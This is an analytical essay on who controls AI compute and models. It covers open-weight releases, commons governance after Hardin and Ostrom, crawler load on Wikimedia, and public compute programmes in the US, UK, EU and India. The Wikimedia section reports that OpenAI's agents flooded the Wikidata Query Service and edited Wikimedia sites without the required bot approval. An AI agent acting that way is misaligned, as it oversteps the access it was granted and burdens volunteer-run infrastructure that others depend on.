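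Developers also benefit from what others do with their models. Tan and colleagues, citing Widder's work, warn that volunteers who write tools, tests and improvements may think they are building shared infrastructure while they enrich a few large firms.

Ergo fits this account rather well, because a customer who downloads it for free may well end up renting Amazon's machines to run it. Amazon tuned the model for its own chips, and a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) said it was unclear how easily the model would run elsewhere at first. Millward's *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (2026) reports that the fastest version runs on Amazon's Trainium chips and produces up to 2,200 tokens a second, compared with just over 400 for the ordinary service.

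*Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, an internet forum for people who run models on their own hardware. Its members know, and often discuss, that most "open" models come without training data. But they also know they could never afford to retrain a large model, so the full recipe would be of little practical use to them, and they judge a release by what they can do with the weights. These are enthusiasts with good hardware, though, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how well open release serves people who have neither the hardware nor the skill.

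A better answer to Widder and colleagues is OpenRouter's usage data, which suggests that publishing weights doesn't give a developer a lasting hold over its users. Meta's models handled 37% of the open-model tokens in OpenRouter's monthly top ten in January 2025. A year later, none of them made the list, and DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi had taken the lead. The number of companies that run models for OpenRouter's customers rose from 78 to 131 in the year to November 2026.

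However, this turnover was among companies that make and host models, while the five hyperscalers' share of the world's computing capacity grew. Cheap models even benefit the owners of chips, because customers who spend less on the model can spend more on running it. That may be why Amazon and Nvidia now give models away. Open release limits what a developer can charge or forbid, but Widder and colleagues are right that it does not similarly limit the companies that own the machines.

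### If the companies stop releasing models

Companies fund nearly all the leading open models, and Tan and colleagues point out that these companies can stop releasing them or tighten the licences at any time. A developer can also withdraw gradually, by publishing only older or smaller versions of the models it sells. The Interconnects newsletter post *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) links the gap between open and closed models to changes in how open models are funded.

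Existing copies would survive. Llama was still the base for about a tenth of new adaptations in early 2026, after a year in which Meta had released few models. But the copies would fall further behind closed models. The best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a year after the last release the gap would be about sixteen months if closed models kept up their present pace. Users could teach an old model new facts or connect it to a search engine, but they would lack the data and often the code to rebuild it with a better design. The stricter definition of open source has a practical benefit here that the forum's members overlook, since another team could take over OLMo or Apertus from its published materials.

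The companies most likely to keep releasing open-weight models are those that earn money from something else, such as Amazon from its cloud and Nvidia from its chips. The supply from China is less certain. Chinese developers' models account for 83% of open-weight use on OpenRouter, and if Beijing restricted exports of advanced models, most of that supply could end at once.

Replacing a lost supplier would cost less than the largest companies' leases might suggest. Mistral trained Large 4 on about 4,000 chips over roughly two months, or about 5.8 million chip-hours. At the $5 per chip-hour assumed above, that is $29 million. This excludes salaries, data, failed experiments and the further training that turned the raw model into a useful product. These may matter more than the chips. OpenEuroLLM has more chip-hours than Mistral used, though on different hardware, but has not yet produced a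 leading model.

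## The case for governance by users, and the overuse it is meant to prevent

Publishing a model's weights gives users a copy, but the developer alone still decides what to train next and when to stop publishing. Supporters of governance by users, also called commons governance, want the people who depend on a resource to make such decisions together. Critics usually object that people who share a resource ruin it.

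### Hardin's argument

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made that objection famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), with the example of a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the money it brings in but bears only a small part of the loss of grass, which all the herders share. Each herder therefore keeps adding animals, and together they destroy the pasture.

Overuse can also happen on a computing cluster. Suppose ten research labs share one, and every job slows down all the others. Each job is worth 100 points minus the total number of jobs. The labs do best as a group with 50 jobs in total, or five each. Every job is then worth 50 points, each lab earns 250, and the group earns 2,500.

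Now one lab considers a sixth job. Its six jobs would be worth 49 points each, or 294 in total, so it would gain 44 points. The other labs' 45 jobs would each lose a point, so the group as a whole would be one point worse off.

The other labs face the same temptation. If a lab has *x* jobs and the cluster has *N*, the lab earns *x*(100 − *N*) points. An extra job brings in about 100 − *N* points but takes one point from each of the lab's existing jobs, so the lab stops adding jobs when 100 − *N* equals *x*. With ten identical labs, *N* is 10*x*, so *x* is 100/11, or about 9.1. The cluster now runs about 91 jobs, and the group earns a third of what it could have.

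| Situation | Jobs per lab | Value of each job | Earnings per lab | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All keep to a quota of five | 5 | 50 | 250 | 2,500 |
| Each lab acts alone | 9.1 | 9.1 | 83 | 826 |
| One lab breaks the quota | 27.5 for the cheat, 5 for the rest | 27.5 | 756 for the cheat, 138 for the rest | 1,994 |

A quota is therefore worth having but hard to maintain. A lab that breaks it while the others obey gains about 506 points. If the others caught every cheat, a penalty just above that gain would be enough to make obeying the better choice. If they catch only one cheat in four, the penalty has to exceed four times the gain, or 2,025 points, which an honest lab would need more than eight rounds to earn.

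Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon". Many readers concluded that a shared resource needs either a private owner or a government to police it.

### Ostrom's reply

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, replied that Hardin had described unregulated access, not a governed commons. In the fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems she studied, outsiders could not take whatever they liked. The users set limits, watched each other and punished people who broke the rules, and some of these arrangements had lasted for centuries. Hardin's phrase "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" describes them quite well. He and Ostrom disagreed over whether users could make and enforce such rules themselves.

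Ostrom and the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker tested this in the laboratory with a game much like the one above. Eight players divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource. The group did best with 36 tokens in the shared resource, while theory predicted that selfish players would put in 64. Players who could not talk put in even more. Once they could talk face to face, they often agreed on a limit and kept to it without anyone enforcing it. Groups that discussed and adopted their own system of fines did best, earning 90% of the maximum after paying the fines. Fines without discussion worked badly, because players punished each other so much that the fines cancelled out the gains.

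Field evidence from Nepal supports the same conclusion. Researchers compiled a database of 229 irrigation systems there and found that those run by farmers generally produced more rice, distributed water more evenly and stayed in better repair than those run by the government.

Ostrom could not find any single rule that worked everywhere, so she looked for more general features that lasting systems shared and failed ones lacked. She arrived at eight "design principles", and about two-thirds of more than 100 later studies supported them. Applied to the ten labs, they would work as follows:

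1. Clear boundaries. The labs list the machines in the pool and the people who may use them, and no member may lend its account to an outside company.
2. Rules that fit local conditions, and benefits that match contributions. A lab that pays a tenth of the costs gets about a tenth of the chip-hours. The pool might run long training jobs at night and keep some chips free by day for short experiments.
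3. Collective choice. The labs vote on the quota and can change it, for instance when new chips arrive.
4. Monitoring. The software that schedules jobs records how many chip-hours each lab uses, and whoever checks the records answers to the labs.
5. Graduated sanctions. A first breach brings a warning, and later ones bring fines or a suspension. The first extra job gains a lab 44 points and further ones gain less, so a fine of 180 points per extra job would deter breaches of any size, even if the pool caught only a quarter of them.
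6. Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes. A lab whose job the pool cancels two days before a conference deadline needs a ruling that afternoon.
7. Recognition of the right to organise. The university or government that hosts the pool lets the labs' rules stand and does not take chips back whenever it has a project of its own.
8. Nested organisation. A thousand labs cannot all meet, so each pool sends a delegate to a regional body, which might arrange loans of spare capacity between pools.

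Monitoring is much easier on a cluster than in a forest. If each lab is limited to five jobs, the scheduling software can block a sixth, so nobody has to catch or punish the lab. But the software cannot check whether a lab described the purpose of its work honestly. Lovén thinks the principles of boundaries and nesting suit a federation of public-compute cooperatives, but finds principles that assume easy monitoring harder to apply to opaque models.

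Public computing programmes tend to give users too little say in collective choices. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, examines the American NAIRR and EuroHPC, a joint body through which European countries pool supercomputers. Both share machines widely, but administrators rather than users decide who is eligible and how much access each user gets.

### Which AI resources suffer overuse

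Hardin's argument applies only where one person's use of a resource leaves less for others and nobody limits what each person takes. It does not apply to published model weights, which people can use without leaving less for others, or to most data centres, whose owners choose their customers.

Memory chips show that a resource can be scarce without anyone overusing it in Hardin's sense. AI data centres and phone makers compete for them, but each buyer pays for the chips it takes, and some drop out as the price rises. This prevents overuse, but it can also make new phones too expensive for some people.

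A price would work on the labs' cluster too. If each job cost 45 points, every lab would choose to submit exactly five. The group's work would again be worth 2,500 points, but 2,250 of them would go to the cluster's owner. Each lab would keep only 25, less than the 83 it earned when nobody set limits. If the labs owned the cluster and shared the fees equally, each would end up with 250.

Users have a reason to want ownership even where a private owner already prevents overuse, because ownership determines who receives the gain from good management. A real owner would have to pay for the machines, so not all of the 2,250 points would be profit, but the labs would have no say in how much profit the owner made.

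In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) object to rationing by price on different grounds. They expect limits on energy and network capacity to push companies towards price tiers and usage caps, and argue that the public has a claim to the output of models trained largely on knowledge it produced. They also oppose unlimited use, because it would consume too much energy.

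Both of Hardin's conditions hold for some of AI's surroundings, such as the water and air that data centres share with their neighbours, and for open websites.

### Crawlers on open websites

Anyone may read and copy Wikipedia, and doing so doesn't use up the articles. But delivering them takes computers and bandwidth, which the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site, pays for largely from donations. AI developers collect training data with crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk. A developer that copies another million pages gets all the benefit, while the foundation pays for sending them.

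By April 2025, the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other files from Wikimedia's sites had risen 50% since January 2024. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* attributes the increase to crawlers rather than human readers.

Crawlers also cost more per page than people do. The Wikimedia Foundation has two primary data centres and five caching centres, which keep copies of popular pages, according to its slides *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*. A rush of readers to one article therefore costs little. Crawlers also request obscure pages that no cache holds, which have to come from a primary data centre. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports that bots account for 65% of this costlier traffic but only about 35% of page views. On average, a bot's page view thus creates roughly three and a half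 times as much costly traffic as a person's.

Foundation staff said in The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, that dealing with non-human traffic also took up a significant amount of their time and resources. Crawlers even visit the foundation's bug tracker and the site where programmers review each other's code.

Limits work only if the foundation can tell who is taking what. In May and June 2025, Wikipedia appeared to have many more readers, a large number of them in Brazil. The foundation later improved its detection and found that much of the increase came from bots designed to look like human visitors, according to heise online's *Wikipedia*.

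In March 2026 the foundation announced that it would restrict requests across all its APIs over the following month, because the automated load had become unsustainable (Tweed, 2026, *New global API rate limits*).

On 13 May the Wikimedia Foundation's Wikidata Query Service, which answers questions from a free database of facts, partly failed. Half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). In October the foundation said that software agents operated by OpenAI had sent the service hundreds of thousands of queries, and that their heavy traffic may have contributed to the outage, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). The foundation did not say that the agents caused the failure by themselves.

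The agents also edited Wikimedia's sites, mostly in test areas that ordinary readers do not see. Wikimedia lets bots edit if their operators disclose them and the volunteer community approves. InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026) notes that these agents had no such approval. Nobody in the community could enforce the rule with a penalty that would matter to OpenAI.

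Smaller sites have fewer defences. Techdirt describes open-source software projects that struggle under aggressive crawlers and cannot practically sue, as some companies have done.

There is strong evidence that crawlers raise costs, but weaker evidence that they do lasting damage. Wikimedia still handles about 25 billion page views a month, and the May outage affected one specialised service. Unlike herders sharing a pasture, the foundation can also expand the resource by adding servers, or it can tighten its limits.

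### Contributors and maintainers

Open sites also depend on people who write, edit and donate. These people usually start out as readers, so a loss of readers matters. Tech Digest's *Wikipedia slams AI firms for unauthorised scraping, demands fair use* reports the foundation's estimate that human traffic to Wikipedia fell by 8% in 2025. AI may explain part of the fall. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) describes a University of Washington paper which found that AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of Google's search results, reduced visits from search engines to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes that measure.

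The evidence on contributions is more direct for Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared activity on Stack Overflow with activity on similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to these sites. Experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, and the quality of posts did not change noticeably, so the site lost more than simple, repetitive questions.

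Stack Overflow lost programmers who got their answers elsewhere and stopped adding new ones. Hardin's model does not cover this kind of loss, because these programmers did not overload the site, and no quota on crawlers would bring them back. AI developers also lose, since their models learned from answers posted there.

Software maintainers can face the opposite problem of too many contributions. Volunteers maintain many widely used open-source programs. When an AI system finds a security flaw in one, somebody has to check the report, write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything else.

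Unlike most crawler visits, a good report is valuable, but it takes up a maintainer's time, and the sender can use the same AI system to produce many more with little extra effort. Ostrom's second principle would suggest that anyone who sends reports in bulk should also supply tested fixes or help pay the people who handle the reports.

### Commons projects in AI

Garrido-Merchán has tried to map the projects that already share AI resources in this way. The taxonomy divides AI into five layers: data, compute, models, energy, and a layer of shared knowledge that includes tests, documentation standards and open software. It combines these with Ostrom's eight principles to form a grid of 40 cells and rates how well existing institutions fill each one. Institutions are most developed for data and least developed for energy. Graduated sanctions are rare in every layer because most projects have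 no penalty for misbehavior other than expulsion.

Under the taxonomy, compute can be a commons even though its owners can easily keep people out, because a commons is a resource whose users decide the rules together. Any group that buys chips jointly could therefore create one.

The paper's main claim is that projects which share only one layer are fragile. For example, a group that controls its data but has no chips may have to hand the data to a cloud company. The claim is plausible, but the paper does not measure how long different kinds of project survive. The ratings are the author's own judgement, which the paper acknowledges by calling the grid "a map, not a measurement". Most of the projects are also only a few years old, too young to compare with irrigation systems that have lasted for generations.

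BLOOM is the best-known large model to come out of such a project. BigScience, an open collaboration of researchers, trained the multilingual, 176-billion-parameter model on a French public supercomputer and released it in 2022. Garrido-Merchán rates the project highly on boundaries, collective choice and monitoring, partly because researchers published a full account of the model's carbon emissions.

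BigScience could choose how to build BLOOM, but it depended on a public grant for access to the machines. Its organisers had also planned the project as a one-year workshop. A model goes out of date much faster than an irrigation canal, so a community that wants to keep a good model has to obtain chips repeatedly.

Other projects share data. In a data trust, people transfer rights over their data to a trustee, who has a legal duty to act in their interest. Suppose 20,000 people with a rare disease put their medical records into a trust, and a drug company wants to train a model on them. A patient acting alone could only accept or refuse the company's terms, and the company would hardly notice a refusal. The trustee can withhold all 20,000 records, and so can insist that the company never passes them to insurers. Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence, who developed the idea in 2019, wanted many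 trusts with different terms, so that people could leave one they disliked and join another.

A data cooperative gives its members more say. Thomas Hardjono and Alex Pentland modelled it on a credit union, a bank that its customers own. Members pool their data, vote on how the cooperative uses them, and share in what it earns. Garrido-Merchán notes that a large cooperative would struggle to check how its members behave.

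Trusts and cooperatives can bargain only over data that developers can't get elsewhere, such as patients' records. A trust for public web pages would have little to withhold.

Hospitals that are not allowed to share records at all can use federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy of the same model on its own patients and sends back only the changes to the weights. A coordinator averages the changes, usually counting those from hospitals with more patients more heavily. If training raises one weight by 0.2 at a hospital with 1,000 patients and by 0.6 at a hospital with 3,000, that weight rises by 0.5 in the shared model. The hospitals then repeat the process from the new model. Whether this counts as commons governance depends on who chooses the goal of the training, because if the coordinator chooses it, the hospitals can only take part or leave.

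Commons governance can also conflict with open release. Under the CARE principles for Indigenous data, a people should have collective authority over data about itself. A community that follows them might record its language to train its own model and refuse to publish the recordings. Supporters of open release would see this as withholding useful data, but the community would be trying to stop companies from profiting from the language without asking its speakers.

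### Free-riding, cost and scale

Critics' first objection is that people can take from a commons without giving anything back. Garrido-Merchán concedes this and adds that the biggest companies profit most from shared tests, software and models but contribute least to their upkeep. One possible answer is a licence with obligations, and the paper gives BLOOM's as an example. But that licence mainly restricts harmful uses and requires users to pass the restrictions on, and it does not require companies that profit from BLOOM to contribute money or work.

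Charging heavy users is more promising. Wikimedia sells fast, high-volume access through Wikimedia Enterprise. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity* reports that such partnerships and donations are the foundation's main sources of revenue. The companies get cleaner data than they could collect with crawlers, and their fees help cover the foundation's costs.

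*Mining the commons* (2026) argues that these deals come "uncomfortably close to enclosure", the process by which landowners fenced off common land for private gain. The comparison seems too strong while anyone can still read and copy the articles for free. But the deals do raise a question about who governs Wikipedia. The foundation has not disclosed the financial terms, so the volunteers who wrote the articles cannot judge whether the price is fair. The foundation may also find it harder to oppose a company that pays a large part of its budget.

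Another objection is that shared governance is slow and laborious, because members have to attend meetings, read proposals and settle quarrels. In the example of the ten labs, cooperation raises the total from 826 points to 2,500, so it would remain worthwhile unless governing themselves used up the 1,674 points gained. Real groups may gain much less. Some projects try to save effort by voting with digital tokens, but Garrido-Merchán warns that few people take part and that those who hold the most tokens can take control. Trusts and cooperatives are sturdier but slower, which is a handicap when the best models change every few months.

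A well-run commons can also treat outsiders badly. Suppose an eleventh lab wants to join the cluster. The group could still earn at most 2,500 points, so each member's share would fall from 250 to 227. The ten labs have good reason to vote against admitting the new lab, however useful its work might be. Lovén makes the related point that in public-compute cooperatives, power passes from investors to whoever designs the rules for allocating chips. A public funder could make open admission a condition of its grant, but members would have less freedom to set their own boundaries.

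The hardest objection to answer is scale. Ostrom's farmers and fishers could usually recognise and talk to each other. In her experiments, players did worst when they were anonymous and could not communicate, and Wikipedia's volunteers are in roughly that position with the operator of a disguised crawler. Supporters reply that the members of a large commons can be institutions rather than individuals, with smaller groups nested inside bigger ones, as in EuroHPC. That could work for universities and hospitals. It might also work for the largest AI companies, which are few enough to negotiate together, but it would not include crawler operators who hide their identity.

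Nesting does not provide chips either. Garrido-Merchán accepts that a data cooperative or an open-model project can be run very well and still depend on computing power that a few organisations control. Farmers can dig an irrigation canal themselves, but ten labs have to buy their chips or persuade someone to lend them.

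## Can public computing reach a useful scale?

Several governments already lend AI chips to people who cannot afford their own. Supporters say these programmes let universities, hospitals and small companies do work that only a few large firms could otherwise do. Some critics say the programmes are too small to matter, and others worry that bigger ones would mostly benefit the companies that sell the equipment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, has warned that public compute may end up "simply subsidising incumbent companies".

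How much computing power a public programme needs depends on its purpose. A team trying to improve cancer treatment may need only a few dozen chips, but a country that wants its own rival to ChatGPT needs many thousands.

### The American programme

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) offers computing, data and models to American researchers, teachers, students, start-ups and small businesses. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* lists 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors as partners. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the partners and reports that the pilot was due to end in January 2026.

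Instead, NSF is making it permanent. In September 2026 it awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR operations centre with a partner in Texas. The award pays for coordination rather than chips. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) lists the centre's tasks, which include running a single website for applicants, training and supporting users, and coordinating the organisations that supply the machines. At the $5 per chip-hour assumed earlier for a recent Nvidia chip, the whole award would rent only about 160 chips around the clock for five years.

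Good coordination could still greatly help a biologist who has never used a supercomputer. But NAIRR can grow only if federal agencies, universities and companies supply more machines. The Texas partner leads a separate NSF computing facility that should supply some of these machines.

The published results mostly count people and projects. NSF reported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students after two years. In September, NSF put the total at over 800 research projects, while Bruch reported about 900 "research teams and educators". These figures are compatible because they count different things at different times. Neither of NSF's two accounts gives NAIRR's total computing capacity, how much of it a typical team receives, or how many applicants reviewers turn away. A count of 900 teams would be the same whether each team received a small cloud credit or a hundred chips for a year.

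The complaint about subsidies is weaker here than elsewhere because companies contribute to NAIRR as well as sell to it. They may still benefit later if researchers get used to their products.

### The British programme

Britain publishes much more about its AI Research Resource (AIRR). The £250 million first stage funded two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The OECD policy database entry *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026) lists 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100, for Isambard-AI and 1,024 Intel chips for Dawn. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists a machine called Zenith at Cambridge instead of Dawn.

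The government has promised more than £1 billion to make AIRR twenty times larger by 2030. It plans to spend up to £2 billion in total on public compute by then, including on a new supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

Applicants can use three main routes, each with a limit on chip-hours. The last column of the table shows how many chips could run nonstop for the whole period under each limit.

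| Route | Intended users | Limit | Chips running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and people testing their code | 10,000 chip-hours in three months | About 5 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized organisations developing AI products | 20,000 chip-hours in three months | About 9 |
| Innovator | Larger research partnerships | 50,000 to 150,000 chip-hours in six months | About 11 to 34 |

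AIRR projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* explains that AIRR allocates computing time through structured calls and gives priority to projects with a clear scientific, economic or social impact. Successful applicants receive only computing time. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* states that Gateway awards include no funding, so teams have to pay their staff from another source.

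Isambard-AI would supply 47.7 million chip-hours a year if all 5,448 of its chips ran continuously. Mistral used about 5.8 million chip-hours to train its Large 4 model, though on different chips. Isambard-AI could supply that many in 44 days, so Britain already owns enough hardware to train a model of roughly that size. It has chosen to divide the time among many users instead, and a 44-day training job would use as much time as 39 of the largest Innovator awards.

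The government can make exceptions. Its Sovereign AI venture fund invests in start-ups and gives them access to AIRR. This new demand is one reason the machines are filling up.

### What the British evaluation found

The government published an evaluation of AIRR's early operation in November 2026. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that the consultancy London Economics judged the first stage a success and called the speed of construction "remarkable". Bristol settled the final design of Isambard-AI in early 2024 and opened the full machine to users in August 2025.

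Universities used AIRR most, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. Scientific Computing World's *Isambard-AI marks first year with 1,000 research projects and major AI breakthroughs* gives a higher total for Isambard-AI alone, probably because it covers a later period and other kinds of user.

The London Economics evaluation found that capacity was sufficient during the period it examined, but it also found signs that capacity was beginning to limit demand. Both findings are harder to interpret because each award is limited. A team that needs a million chip-hours has little reason to apply for 150,000, so its need may never appear in the records.

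The machines also fall behind newer ones quickly, so a programme has to keep buying hardware to maintain its position. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking of supercomputers, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

In a London Economics survey of users, the vast majority said the benefits of AIRR outweighed the time and resources needed to get access, and about two-fifths said it had led to new innovations, products or services.

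A survey like this is a good way to find out whether the application form is too long, whether the software works and what users want next. It cannot show how much of the users' success is due to AIRR. Suppose 1,000 teams apply, the programme admits 400, and 160 of those later create a new product. If 180 of the 600 rejected teams also create one, using chips they rent or borrow, the success rates are 40% and 30%. At most about 40 of the 160 products are then due to the programme, and perhaps fewer, because reviewers probably chose the stronger teams. (These numbers are invented.)

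A companion report faces the same difficulty. Its central estimate is that British spending on AI compute returns £6 for every £1, but any such estimate depends on what researchers and companies would have done without the public machines.

### An implausible demand estimate

In another study for the government, the consultancy Technopolis tried to estimate how much AI compute Britain needs. Salmon reports that it put current demand at 33 to 40 billion hours a year on Nvidia H100 chips.

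A year has 8,760 hours, so this demand would keep between 3.8 and 4.6 million H100s running nonstop. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million at the end of 2025, and the world had bought roughly 20 million by then. It is hard to believe that one medium-sized country needs more than twice as much compute as OpenAI was using, even though data centres abroad meet some British demand and the world's stock of chips has grown since.

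The study's other findings make the figure look even less likely. It estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of British demand, which would be 5 to 6 billion chip-hours a year. Isambard-AI, by far the largest AIRR machine in the evaluation, can supply less than 1% of that. The 15% may be a share of users rather than of chip-hours, or there may be a mistake in the units. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, the total is not a sound basis for deciding how many chips to buy.

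The forecasts also differ widely. Technopolis expects demand to reach 1.1 trillion chip-hours by 2031, about thirty times the current estimate. In 2025 the UK government expected demand to grow only 5.7-fold by 2035.

The survey behind the study may be part of the problem. techUK's *High-performance computing for AI* invited anyone who used or expected to use advanced computing to reply, so the respondents selected themselves. Technopolis acknowledges that users of national facilities are probably overrepresented. People who do not expect to pay for chips also have little reason to limit their estimates of how many they will need.

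### Europe's purchase guarantee

The European Union is attempting something much larger. It already funds 19 AI Factories, which are attached to public supercomputers and provide computing and support. On 30 July 2026, EuroHPC, Europe's joint supercomputing body, opened a tender for up to seven "gigafactories". Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips and about four times the power of the largest data centres now running in the EU. About €10 billion would come from the EU and its member states, and €20 billion from private investors.

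Companies, investors and public bodies can bid as a consortium to build an EU AI gigafactory. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU could have helped pay for construction but instead promised to buy computing time. The consortium raises the money and builds the site. Once the machines are running, public bodies pay for a guaranteed share of the time.

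The EU's commitment cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match it. If the equipment costs €3 billion (an assumed figure), the guarantee works as follows:

1. The EU promises up to 17% of €3 billion, or €510 million.
2. The participating states promise at least another €510 million.
3. The consortium can therefore count on about €1.02 billion in public purchases, equal to 34% of the cost of the equipment.
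4. It still has to finance the full €3 billion in advance, as well as the buildings and power supply. The European Commission estimates the total investment at no less than €4 to €5 billion per site.

A further limit, set per site, would slightly reduce the EU's contribution in some cases. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that EU funding stops at €500 million per site in one of the tender's two project categories and €1 billion in the other.

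A site with 100,000 chips could supply 4.38 billion chip-hours over five years. €1.02 billion would buy about 12% of them at €2 per chip-hour, or about 6% at €4. Only the time that public bodies buy would count as public compute under the usual definition, so seven gigafactories would add far less public capacity than the total capacity of their 700,000 chips.

The guarantee protects taxpayers if a site never opens, because public bodies buy computing time only once the machines are running. But if the market price of a chip-hour falls between the contract and the opening, public bodies may pay too much, and the difference is a subsidy to the operator. Even at a fair price, having a guaranteed customer makes it easier for the operator to borrow. The tender documents, quoted by Open Future, promise "exceptional revenue predictability".

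Not all of the money is secure. The EU has committed €1 billion to the first phase, which would cover fewer than two guarantees of €510 million. Another €4 billion depends on the EU budget after 2027. National contributions vary. Portugal has offered up to €200 million for computing time at a proposed site in Sines, which EuroHPC would match, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). The two contributions would cover 13% of a €3 billion equipment bill rather than 34%.

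The EU wants the sites operating by mid-2028, according to Andrei Stan's *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* (2026), but the tender is already late. Bids were originally due on 12 November. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that none had arrived and that the deadline had moved to 3 December. The lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline is weak evidence of low interest, because bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days. On 30 November El Derecho reported another extension, to 30 December, for the category in which Spain plans to bid. Sedlák, in *Sliby vs. realita*, gives the new deadline as 4 February 2027, which may apply to the other category. A manager at České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company that hopes to build a gigafactory, complained to Sedlák that the latest delay did not look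 very professional.

### Why hyperscalers may be the main customers

In the example above, the consortium has to sell 88 to 94% of its computing time to customers other than the guaranteed public buyers. Banks lend more readily against long contracts with large customers, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google could promise to rent 20,000 chips for several years, while few European start-ups could. The Commission's analysis of the European market, cited by Open Future, finds that operators often lease new data-centre space to these three companies because it brings a faster return.

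The tender therefore lets hyperscalers act as "anchor customers", large early buyers whose contracts make a site financially viable. They can keep control of the services they run there, which may be exempt from the gigafactory's rules on European sovereignty. Bidders who rely on a few large customers must present a plan and timetable for attracting more European customers.

Open Future objects that a project intended to reduce Europe's dependence on a few technology companies may need revenue from those same companies. The project could still be useful, since a half-empty gigafactory would help European users even less. But if Amazon rented most of a site at a price made possible by public guarantees, taxpayers would be helping Amazon expand. The contracts could prevent this by limiting the share of computing time hyperscalers may rent and lowering the limit each year. The Ada Lovelace Institute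 likewise recommends exploring conditions on who may use public compute, and shielding public strategies from industry lobbying.

The equipment will also come largely from American companies. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to help the consortia get hardware.

### India's discounted chips

India shows how a government with less money can get access to many chips quickly. In March 2024, its cabinet approved about 104 billion rupees, then worth roughly $1.25 billion, for the IndiaAI Mission, which pays for chips as well as things like data and training. If the 18,000 discounted chips that Sitaraman and Parek describe ran nonstop, they would supply about 158 million chip-hours a year. That is more than three times what Isambard-AI can supply, though the chips may differ in power.

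The government pays up to 40% of the remaining cost for eligible users. If a chip-hour costs $2 and the state pays 40% of it, $1 million supports 1.25 million chip-hours, compared with 500,000 if the state paid the full price. Charging users the rest also discourages them from asking for chips they don't need. But a user would still owe $12,000 for a 10,000-chip-hour project, while a British team on the Gateway route would get the same computing time for free. A rich start-up can afford that bill more easily than a linguist at a provincial university.

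India's scheme is the most open of the four to the complaint that public compute subsidises companies, because much of the money goes to private cloud firms and the state keeps no machines when the contracts end. Competition between bidders helps keep the price down, but the complaints about ageing chips suggest that a government that chooses the lowest bid also has to check the quality of the hardware.

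### Compared with the hyperscalers

In June 2026, Bogaart and colleagues put the hyperscalers' capital spending at $156.1 billion for the first quarter and projected $770 billion for the year and more than $1 trillion for 2027. Not all of this spending is on AI. At the rate projected for 2026, these companies spend about $88 million an hour. The table shows how long they would take to spend as much as each public programme's budget, assuming that a euro is worth $1.15 and a pound $1.33.

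| Programme | Money | Hyperscalers spend as much in |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations centre, five years | $35 million | 24 minutes |
| Isambard-AI | £225 million | 3.4 hours |
| IndiaAI Mission, all activities | $1.25 billion | 14 hours |
| British public compute until 2030 | £2 billion | 30 hours |
| Gigafactories, public share | €10 billion | 5.4 days |
| Gigafactories, total | €30 billion | 16 days |

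The Isambard-AI figure comes from *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026). The comparison understates NAIRR's resources, because partners provide most of them and their contributions do not appear in the operations budget.

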